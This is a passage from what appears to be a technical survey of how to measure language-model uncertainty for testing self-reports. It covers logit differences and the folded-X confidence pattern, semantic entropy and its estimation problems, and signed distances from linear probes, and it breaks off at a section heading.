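In the contrast task, a model received two patches of visual noise and had to pick the one with higher contrast. Every trial used new patches. In the size task, it had to pick the larger of two circles, whose positions shifted slightly from trial to trial. In the shape task, it classified a rounded square as more angular or more round, while the shape's size and position varied.

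Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. Gemini Flash 3, which reasons before it answers, did only the contrast task. Qwen and Gemma 3 also did the population comparison, a memory task in which they had to choose the city with more people from a pair.

To test for confidence at fixed difficulty, the researchers grouped trials by the strength of the evidence and fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each group. In every task they analysed, the models were more often correct when |LD| was larger. Qwen's coefficients were 4.12 on contrast, 1.46 on size and 1.97 on shape, while Gemma 3's were 0.55, 0.53 and 0.29 on the same tasks. A coefficient of 0.55 means that each additional unit of |LD| multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. On the contrast task, Qwen's |LD| separated right answers from wrong ones better than the strength of the evidence did,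 with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.864.

For the folded-X, they measured how |LD| changed with the strength of the evidence, separately for correct and wrong answers:

| Task | Model | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen 2.5 | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Contrast | Gemma 3 | +48.74 | flat |
| Contrast | Gemma 4 | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Contrast | Gemini Flash 3 (standardised) | +13.84 | −19.10 |
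| Size | Qwen 2.5 | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Shape | Gemma 3 | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Shape | Gemma 4 | +150.94 | −34.55 |
| Cities | Qwen 2.5 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Cities | Gemma 3 | +0.68 | −0.59 |

The folded-X also appeared for Qwen on shape and for Gemma 3 on size. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size results because its accuracy was only 50.9%. The one exception was Gemma 3 on contrast, where |LD| stayed level on errors. The researchers treat this result as neutral because the slope neither fell, as the theory predicts, nor rose, which would have contradicted it.

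The slopes for different tasks are not comparable, because each task has its own scale of evidence. Within the contrast task, Gemma 3's logit difference grew six times as fast as Qwen's for the same change in the image, so a logit is not a common unit across models. Two models with the same error rate at a logit difference of 2 may have different margins for error.

The city task shows that a signal can have all four signatures and still predict correctness poorly. Qwen was right on 61.8% of pairs and Gemma 3 on 60.5%, and |LD| separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 in both models.

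### How a bias can imitate the signatures

Several of these models leaned towards one answer, which complicates the results. In the size task, the lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger than the upper one's for Qwen to choose "below" half the time, and about 7% larger for Gemma 3.

A bias like this can produce the last two signatures without any noise. Suppose a model's logit difference is exactly Δ − 0.08. The model errs when Δ is between 0 and 0.08, and within that range |LD| shrinks as the evidence gets stronger, so the slope on errors is negative. |LD| also predicts correctness at fixed difficulty. Two cases with Δ at +0.04 and −0.04 are equally difficult, but the model gets the first wrong with an |LD| of 0.04 and the second right with an |LD| of 0.12.

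Some of the folded-X in Qwen's size results and Gemma 4's contrast results may therefore come from bias. Gemma 4's midpoint was off by 0.043, which is more than the 0.038 range over which its choices went from 25% to 75%. For Gemma 3 on size, the researchers repeated the fixed-difficulty test relative to the model's own midpoint, and |LD| still predicted correctness.

The shape task is more convincing. The researchers set zero at the point where each model was equally likely to give either answer, which removes nearly all the bias, and |LD| still fell steeply on errors. The drawback is that "correct" then means "on the side of the boundary where this model usually puts such shapes". This is arguably an advantage for research on self-reports, because a report about a model's own disposition is also about a boundary specific to that model.

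### Withholding answers

The researchers also checked whether the logit difference predicts what a model does next. They showed Qwen its earlier answers on the contrast task and told it to withhold any answer it didn't think had a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of them. Its accuracy was 92.2% over all the answers and 99.95% over those it didn't withhold. The logit difference predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the evidence, and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843.

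The paper calls this policy near-optimal, which is true only of the accuracy of the answers Qwen released. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so a well-calibrated model following the 60% instruction would have released most of them. Qwen's decisions agreed with a simple cutoff on |LD| in 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers would agree about 78% of the time. The logit difference helps predict which answers a model will withhold, but the abstention threshold has to be measured separately.

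### Blurred images

The folded-X disappeared in a more complicated task. The researchers showed computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset to Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 and asked whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain kind of object was present. They made the questions harder by blurring the images. On correct answers, |LD| rose as the images became sharper, with slopes between +0.35 and +1.22. On errors, the slopes were close to zero, between −0.09 and +0.14.

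Adding |LD| to the amount of blur still improved predictions of correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. However, the evidence from Qwen is weaker than it looks. Qwen tended to say yes, so the researchers kept only questions whose true answer was yes. On those questions, a model that leans towards yes will have a larger |LD| on average when it is right, even if it ignores the image. With a lean of 1 and noise of 1, |LD| would average 1.29 when the model is right and 0.53 when it is wrong, the same as with real evidence of strength 1. Gemini's results are more informative because it had no such lean and answered both kinds of question.

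The researchers do not count the missing folded-X as a refutation, because the prediction assumes that the experimenter knows which way the evidence points and how it affects the model's internal reading. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it affects the reading. They give the example of a model that must judge which of two items it has seen more often during an experiment. If it cannot separate familiarity gained during the experiment from familiarity it already had, it could use its own evidence perfectly and still fail a test based on the experimenter's evidence. The defence is fair, but if the task could not have counted against the theory, it cannot support the theory either. The researchers accept this and leave the question open for complex reasoning.

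Research on human confidence gives a more specific reason not to expect a folded-X here. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, consider a driver reading a traffic light in heavy rain, who sees the colour dimly but can also see that it is raining. In their simulations, an ideal observer with good information about how hard each case is becomes more confident on easier cases even when it is wrong.

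*Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, by Xue, Fung and Rahnev, reports the same contrast in people who judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right of a reference line. Tilting the stripes further from the line lowered confidence in wrong answers, while making the stripes clearer raised it. Blur resembles a change in the stripes' clarity, since it alters image quality rather than distance from a boundary.

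Nearly all of the thirty small neural networks that Xue and colleagues trained on the task showed a folded-X for both changes, so networks do not automatically adjust for image quality. A large model might adjust, and the flat slopes would be consistent with a partial adjustment. In that case, the logit difference would have failed the test because it contained more information about correctness, not less.

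### A probability or a strength

Even a perfect folded-X would not show whether the logit difference represents the model's estimate of the probability that it is right or the raw strength of the evidence. When all the evidence is equally reliable, that probability increases steadily with the strength of the evidence, so both quantities put cases in the same order and show all four signatures.

The probability that an answer is correct and the raw strength of the evidence for it can differ when the reliability of the model's internal reading varies. Suppose the true evidence is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the internal reading is 1.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that A is correct is 95%. If the standard deviation is 2, it is only 68%. A logit difference that represented the probability would fall from 3 to 0.75, while one that represented raw strength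 would stay the same, even though the answers would be wrong more often in the second case.

To tell these apart, experimenters must vary reliability separately from the evidence. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* sets the same requirement for studies of people. The visual tasks varied the two together. Until someone runs such an experiment, we can't assume that equal logit differences mean equal chances of being right, for example when a dataset mixes sharp and blurred images. This matters more for reports such as "my answer is correct" than for reports about which answer the model will give, because the logits determine that choice whatever they represent.

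The folded-X pattern also cannot show that confidence comes from the same signal that drove the decision. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* reports simulations in which the pattern also appears when confidence comes from a separate assessment of the decision, as verbal confidence appears to.

### Comparing reports with a model's own probabilities

Logit differences can measure a report as well as the state that it is about. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song and colleagues used them for both. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The model's state was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two sentences:

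ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

To measure the self-report, they asked the model a question such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the log-probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They then swapped the sentences, asked again and averaged the two results, which removes any bias toward one of the numbers. They call this averaged difference ΔMeta.

If a model has access to its own internal state, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches another model's. The same result could occur without such access, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song and colleagues therefore controlled for how similar each pair of models was. The most similar pairs were versions of the OLMo 2 model that differed only in the random order of their training data.

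The researchers found no advantage for a model's own state. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the 21 models, the correlation between reports and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. When the reports and probabilities came from unrelated models, it was only 0.03 lower on average. The result was similar when models chose between two final words for a text, whether the text was from Wikipedia, recent news, scrambled nonsense or random words. The models had not simply misunderstood the grammar questions, since they answered them with above-chance accuracy, and those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when the researchers compared string probabilities.

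The comparison with near-identical models is less decisive than it seems, because even a real advantage for a model's own probabilities would be small. If a model's reports depend only on its own probabilities and noise, and its twin's probabilities correlate with them at 0.9, its reports will match the twin's probabilities nine tenths as well as its own. The OLMo models' reports correlated with probabilities at about 0.14 on the sentence pairs, so one would expect an advantage of only about 0.015. The estimate was −0.011, which was not statistically significant. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also cautions that the conclusion rests on null results. The small gap between related and unrelated models is better evidence, since it suggests that the reports draw mostly on knowledge that many models share.

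Some of the mismatch may also arise because five of the eight prompts were about a different boundary, namely whether a sentence was good, grammatical or acceptable English. Only the other three, which were about which sentence the model would produce, elicited self-reports about the state that ΔDirect measures. A model could classify a sentence as ungrammatical and still give it a higher probability than the grammatical alternative because its words are common.

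Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found privileged access partly because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, in which models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they share their own learned concepts, but don't need to monitor their own processing to do so.

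None of these comparisons tests for error clustering. One could test for it with the same data by sorting the sentence pairs by the size of ΔDirect and counting how often ΔMeta has the opposite sign. The test should use all 1,048 pairs, because the 294 on which models disagreed probably include few that are far from the boundary.

### Hidden, biased and conditional logits

Most researchers cannot see the logits of the leading commercial models. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn log-probabilities from its reasoning models, Google has disabled them for Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict whether a closed model's response is right, with an AUROC of 0.862. This estimates correctness rather than distance from the choice boundary, so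 outsiders still have to estimate that distance by sampling the closed model repeatedly and counting its answers.

Where logits are available, the answer format can shift them. Suppose a model's logit difference in favour of yes is 3 when M stands for yes and V for no, and 1 when the letters are swapped. Averaging the two gives 2, which removes the effect of a preference for M but not of a preference for saying yes, which affected Qwen's answers with the blurred images. Correcting for a preference for yes requires questions for which yes and no are equally often correct, or a version of the question with the opposite meaning.

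The two answer tokens may also have little combined probability. If a model is most likely to begin with "I'm sorry", the gap between "Yes" and "No" reveals little about what it will do. This makes refusal a difficult case, since a model can refuse in many ways and may open with polite words before refusing. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" after the question "Would you refuse this request?" measures how settled the *report* is, so using it as the distance to the refusal boundary would be circular.

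A reasoning model's final logits depend on the reasoning it has already written. Once that reasoning names an answer, the logit difference becomes extreme and no longer shows how close the decision was. For Gemini Flash 3, the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and then asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the logit difference still varied from case to case.

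The logit difference gives the distance for one line of reasoning. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a question end with a logit difference of +6 and half with −6. Every attempt looks far from the boundary, yet the model picks A and B equally often. If a self-report comes before any reasoning, the experimenter should sample many lines of reasoning, convert each logit difference to a probability, and average the probabilities. If the report comes afterwards and is about the answer just reached, the relevant distance is the logit difference for that line of reasoning.

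## Grouping free-form answers by meaning

The logit difference works when a single token decides the answer. In free text, a model can word the same answer in many ways, so its token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the answer. Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The first tokens of these three phrasings have equal logits, even though the model is certain of the answer.

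Comparing whole answers instead of first tokens does not solve the problem. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of outcome i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and ln k when k outcomes are equally likely. Over exact wordings, the model that is certain of Paris has an entropy of 1.10 nats. A second model that always writes "It's" and then a city, but is torn between Paris and Madrid, has an entropy of only 0.69. Semantic entropy avoids this mistake by treating all wordings of the same answer as one outcome.

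### From ten answers to one number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The standard procedure comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Have a second model judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" on its own is not a statement.
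3. Take the answers in order. Compare each with the first member of every existing group, and either add it to a group that matches or start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability of each group.
5. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the earlier question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. The entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning gives:

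| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugeno | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Tanaka | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Pauling | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90.

This example uses what Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete version, which estimates a group's probability from the number of answers in it. Their main version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. To correct for length, they first average the log-probability over an answer's tokens, though they say this has little theoretical justification. Averaging can badly distort the groups' shares. If a one-token answer and a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.1, averaging leaves the first at 0.1 and raises the second to 0.79, so the shares become 11% and 89%. Counts do not have this problem, so the discrete version is better for measuring distance.

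The sampling settings also affect the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. If the model gives one name a probability of 92% and another 8%, the second name is never sampled, and the entropy falls from 0.28 to zero. An experimenter should therefore use the same settings to measure distance and to test the self-report.

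Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the main one.

### Why entropy is not a distance

With two groups, entropy always falls as the split becomes more lopsided, so it ranks cases correctly by distance from the boundary. But it doesn't show which side of the boundary a case is on, and it changes very little near a tie. If x is the log-odds of one group, entropy near the boundary is approximately ln 2 − x²/8, so moving from x = 0 to x = 0.5 lowers it by only 0.03.

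With more than two groups, even the order can be wrong:

| Shares of the groups | Entropy | Leader's lead in log-probability | Lowest error rate when predicting the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 66% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.79 | 40% |

The last case has the highest entropy in the table but a clear leader. It is much further from the choice boundary than the even split is, and the model's next answer is easier to predict. Sorting by entropy would still rank it as the most borderline of the five. If the model predicted its own answers well in such cases, any real clustering of its errors near the boundary would look weaker than it is.

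Low entropy shows that the choice is settled, if the estimate is accurate, because the largest group's share is always at least e^(−H). For example, an entropy of 0.33 means that the largest group has a share of at least about 72%. High entropy can mean either that the largest groups are close in size or that one group is much larger than each of many small ones.

Signed distances can be calculated from the groups' shares instead of entropy, as with the probabilities of single-token answers. In the award example, the log-odds of the Sugeno group are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = +0.41, and the log-ratio of its share to that of the next-largest group is ln(0.6 / 0.3) = +0.69.

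### Settled on the wrong answer

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. For example, when they asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They say the measure is not suited to consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. A model that has learned a misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, so the semantic entropy is near zero even though the model is on the wrong side of the correctness boundary.

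Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In four models, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60. In one analysis, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Entropy is about 0.117 when 97.5% of sampled answers share one meaning and 2.5% share another, so the samples mostly agreed even when the model was wrong. Probes trained on the same models' activations had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, but they were tested on answers that the researchers supplied, one right and one wrong for each question, rather than on the models' own answers.

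How much a misconception matters depends on the report. Low entropy is correct for "I would give the same answer again", which is true, but it does not reveal that "I know the answer" is false. Suppose a model says "I know the answer" whenever its ten answers agree, and the shared answer is a misconception in 15% of those cases. The error rate at the low-entropy end of the scale will be 15%, however confident the model is, which looks like a lapse rate. The log-odds of the *correct* group would place these cases far on the negative side and show that the errors are all in the same direction. Computing those log-odds requires an answer key, which semantic entropy was designed not to need.

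### Too few samples

Ten samples usually miss some of the answers a model could give, which makes the estimated entropy too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten-sample estimates with 100-sample estimates, which it treated as the truth, for five models and four question sets. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats. Part of this error arises because ten samples can never give an entropy above 2.30 nats.

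The bias grows with the number of groups, so it distorts comparisons between questions. With ten samples, the average estimate for an even two-way split is 0.64 instead of 0.69. For five groups with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.99 instead of 1.23. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) treats the bias as a roughly constant offset when the sample size is fixed, which may be reasonable for comparing methods on the same questions.

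McCabe and colleagues start from a correction that ecologists use when they have not yet seen every species. It estimates coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to groups already seen, as C = 1 − f₁ / n, where f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one answer. The corrected entropy is

H = −Σ C·p_i ln(C·p_i) / (1 − (1 − C·p_i)^n)

Multiplying by C reserves some probability for unseen groups, and the denominator gives extra weight to rare groups because a sample is likely to miss them. In the award example, one group has a single answer, so C is 0.9 and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06. The formula fails if all ten answers differ, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues' own version avoids this problem by estimating the total number of meanings differently, and it had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, the typical error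 fell to 0.8 or 0.9 nats.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, point out that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so no correction can remove the bias completely. In their simulations with more groups than samples, the estimators with the lowest bias tended to vary most from sample to sample. Their own method, which estimates the unseen probability by finding a value consistent with the sample, had the lowest average error in those simulations.

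McCabe and colleagues also found that two estimates of the number of meanings predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. But the number of meanings is an even worse measure of distance than entropy, because it is two for both a 99/1 split and a 50/50 split. So a measure can detect wrong answers well without tracking how close the model is to changing its answer.

### Deciding which answers match

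Everything so far assumes that the answers are grouped correctly. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested the tools that compare answers. They gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29, where 1 means equivalent. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, made the opposite mistake. It gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because they differed only in the key fact.

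Entailment models thus tend to split groups and raise the entropy, while encoders tend to merge groups and lower it. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that missed entailments inflate entropy, particularly for short trivia answers. In the award example, if the judge separated three short Sugeno answers from three long ones, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31. The log-odds and the lead would also fall, because each Sugeno group would have three answers, the same number as Tanaka.

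Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods improved the prediction of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests, and the best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Better prediction does not prove better grouping, because an encoder that scattered wrong answers into separate groups would also predict errors well. The training examples paired correct answers with each other and with wrong ones, but never paired two matching wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues say that their encoder groups answers that agree whether or not they are correct, but this needs to be checked before the encoder is used to measure distance.

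Sometimes there is no single right grouping, and how fine the groups should be depends on the self-report. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the judge separated them because the year does not entail the date. These answers belong together if the self-report is "I know the year", but not if it is "I know the date".

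The order of the answers can also affect the grouping. Suppose a judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure produces two groups (entropy 0.64) if it starts with A, and one group (entropy zero) if it starts with B. *Intent Factored Generation* removes this dependence by putting all linked answers into one group, but a single false match can then join two large groups. More samples do not necessarily make up for an unreliable judge. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) and *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) prove that how fast estimates can improve with more samples depends on which answers the judge confuses, even when its error rates are known.

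### Measuring spread without strict groups

Some variants measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding only whether they match. They put the similarities in a table with one row and one column per answer. They then compute the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how its rows overlap. The simplest form first divides the table by the number of answers. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are the shares of the groups, and the result is ordinary semantic entropy. With two answers of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of 0.8, the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0 for a full match and 0.69 for a complete mismatch.

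Kernel language entropy, from 2024, is a more elaborate version of semantic entropy that treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, from 2025, directly uses the similarities between pairs of answers. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison of methods for detecting wrong answers, kernel language entropy ranked in the top three, ahead of semantic entropy, while the nearest-neighbour method came sixth. Both methods require extra choices, such as which similarity function to use.

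Other variants still group the answers but use different methods. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) has a language model compare the answers, then groups them with a clustering method meant to tolerate the model's mistakes. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings. This takes less compute but risks merging contradictory answers, as Hoche and colleagues' test shows.

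None of these variants adds a sign. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method that comes closer, called Self-Assessment. It turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the model's probability for each. This would give every free-form answer a logit and make a signed lead easy to calculate. But choosing from a list is a different task from answering freely, and a model may be nearer the boundary in one than in the other.

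### Predicting the spread before the model answers

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to estimate the spread of answers from the model's activations. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) labeled many questions as having high or low semantic entropy and trained probes to predict the label. The probes had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, and did nearly as well on activations from before the model had written anything.

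In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B background passages that contained the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although the probe had never seen such passages in training. On unfamiliar question sets, the semantic entropy probes predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by between 2 and 11 AUROC points. On familiar question sets, both kinds of probe did about equally well.

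These probes also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA. Dividing entropy into "high" and "low" also discards most of the ranking needed to measure distance, though the probe's probability for "high" recovers some of it.

Semantic self-distillation keeps more of the information. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and converted them into embeddings. They then trained a small "student" network to predict the whole distribution of embeddings from the model's activations at the end of the question. The student's output is a mixture of bell curves in 16 dimensions. The spread of this mixture q is

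H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

where z is a point in the embedding space. The integral is large when the predicted answers are concentrated in one place, so H₂ is then low. Phillips and colleagues compared methods for predicting wrong answers, averaged over seven models:

| Method | Answers sampled per question | AUROC, trivia (TriviaQA) | AUROC, exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
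| Semantic entropy probe | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Self-distillation | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The student roughly matched the sampled spread it learned from, but semantic entropy was clearly better on trivia. On TriviaQA, the student did better than the sampled spread for four of the seven models. Phillips and colleagues suggest this is partly because the sampled spread is zero whenever a model repeats the same wrong answer, whereas the student can still rank such questions.

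Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, ranked the methods differently on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for a correctness probe and 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. The difference is probably due in part to timing, since their probe read activations while the model was answering and then evaluating its answer, whereas the probe in Phillips and colleagues' comparison used activations from the question alone. Reading activations before the model answers is safer for testing self-reports, because asking a model to evaluate itself may change its state.

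In practice, the student is too coarse to supply a sign as well, though in principle one could get it by comparing the likelihoods the student assigns to two rival answers. It could tell a model's own answer from an answer to an unrelated question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, but it picked the right option from four similar ones only 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models themselves answered 36% to 55% of the same questions correctly without seeing the options.

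### Which self-reports the measure suits

Grouping by meaning suits reports about open-ended knowledge, such as "I know who won this award" or "I would name the same person if you asked again". The question should have one right answer, because a model that gives ten different correct answers has high entropy even though it doesn't lack the knowledge. McCabe and colleagues' test sets include questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer.

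Long answers need an extra step because they contain many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues extracted each claim, generated questions that the claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the model's answers to those questions. A self-report about a long text should likewise address one claim at a time.

The measure works poorly for yes-or-no reports. With only two possible answers, a count already gives a signed distance, and converting it to entropy removes the sign. Mixing question types adds another problem, because the entropy of a yes-or-no question can never exceed 0.69, even if the model is evenly split. Kossen and colleagues had this problem with BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. Their probe for Llama 2 7B did suspiciously well there, even on early layers, and they think it had probably learned to recognise the type of question.

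Grouping answers by meaning works particularly badly for refusal. Suppose a model writes a different poem each of the ten times a user asks for one. It never refuses, so the request is far from the refusal boundary, but all ten answers differ in meaning and the entropy reaches its ten-sample maximum of 2.30. An entailment judge could also split refusals by the reasons they give. For a report about refusal, the right groups are "refused" and "answered", and the log-odds of the refusal rate already measure the distance to the boundary between them.

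## Distance from a probe's dividing line

Unlike sampling consistency, logit differences and semantic entropy, which start from a model's answers, a probe uses the model's hidden activations. Researchers can therefore use a probe while the model is still reading a question, and for behaviour that no single token determines. The probe distance is the signed distance of an activation vector from the flat surface where the probe's classification changes.

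### From a score to a distance

A linear probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. The verdict changes where the score is zero. Dividing the score by the length of w turns it into a distance:

x = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

With only two activations, the boundary is a line. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −10, so ‖w‖ = 5. The point (4, 2) has a score of 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and lies 2 units from the line on the positive side. The point (0, 1) has a score of −6 and lies 1.2 units away on the negative side, while (2, 1) is on the line. Doubling w and b doubles every score but doesn't move the line or change the distances.

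In a logistic probe, the score is also the log-odds that a case belongs to the positive class. Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty shortens w, which pulls every probability towards 50% even if the boundary doesn't move. With no penalty, the weights grow without limit whenever a plane separates the training examples perfectly. Such a plane nearly always exists when each example has thousands of activations and there are only hundreds of examples. So a probability of 99.9% from a probe is weak evidence that a case is far from the boundary.

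A simpler probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₀:

w = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The boundary of a difference-of-means probe crosses the line between the two class averages at its midpoint and at a right angle. This method ignores how much each activation varies within a class, which can change which side of the boundary a point falls on. Suppose the averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The difference between the averages is (2, 6), so the noisier activation gets three times the weight. Dividing each entry by its activation's variance gives (2, 0.67) instead. The point (1, −2) is at a signed distance of −1.6 from the first boundary and +0.3 from the second, so the two probes classify it differently. If the activations vary independently and each has the same variance in both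 classes, the second boundary is the best possible line, and logistic regression approaches it as the training set grows.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) divides by the variance for this reason. In Gemma 3, a single activation accounts for much of the total variance. Without the correction, the probes failed to separate the two classes, or reversed them, over whole ranges of layers.

### Where the plane lies

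Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks cases. Changing b moves the boundary without changing the ranking, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and a boundary in the wrong place. An experimenter who used signed distances from such a probe would find a shifted-threshold pattern even in the reports of a model that makes no mistakes.

The mix of training cases is one thing that can misplace a probe's boundary. Cho and colleagues trained their probes on one right and one wrong answer to each question, so a well-fitted boundary lies where right and wrong answers are equally likely in that balanced set. In an experiment where 90% of the answers are right, the cases on that boundary are right 90% of the time. Adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score of a well-calibrated logistic probe corrects for the difference. The safest check is to find where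 the target condition starts to hold in the experiment's cases.

### The unit of distance

Ordinary distance treats one unit of every activation as equal. If some activations vary much more than others, one can instead measure distance relative to their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The distance from the same plane is then

x = (w·h + b) / √(wᵀΣw)

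The denominator is the standard deviation of the probe's score, so x is the number of standard deviations between a case and the boundary. In the example with w = (3, 4), suppose the two activations vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The denominator is √(9 × 1 + 16 × 9), or 12.4, and the distances of 2 and −1.2 become 0.81 and −0.49. This divides every distance by the same number, so the signs and the order stay the same. Rescaling the activations before training, however, can change which plane the probe learns.

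The unit doesn't affect whether a single probe's errors cluster near the boundary, but it matters when researchers compare probes, layers or models. Martorell and Bianchi had to add vectors of very different lengths to make models sound happier or sadder. Their middle setting was a vector of length 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 1,000 in Gemma 3 27B. A raw distance of 4 is therefore a substantial change in the Llama model and a negligible one in the Gemma model. Standard deviations are easier to compare, but they depend on the test cases. If one model's test set contains only moderate requests and another's ranges from harmless to criminal, one standard deviation is a much smaller difference in the first set than in the second.

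### What separates right answers from wrong ones

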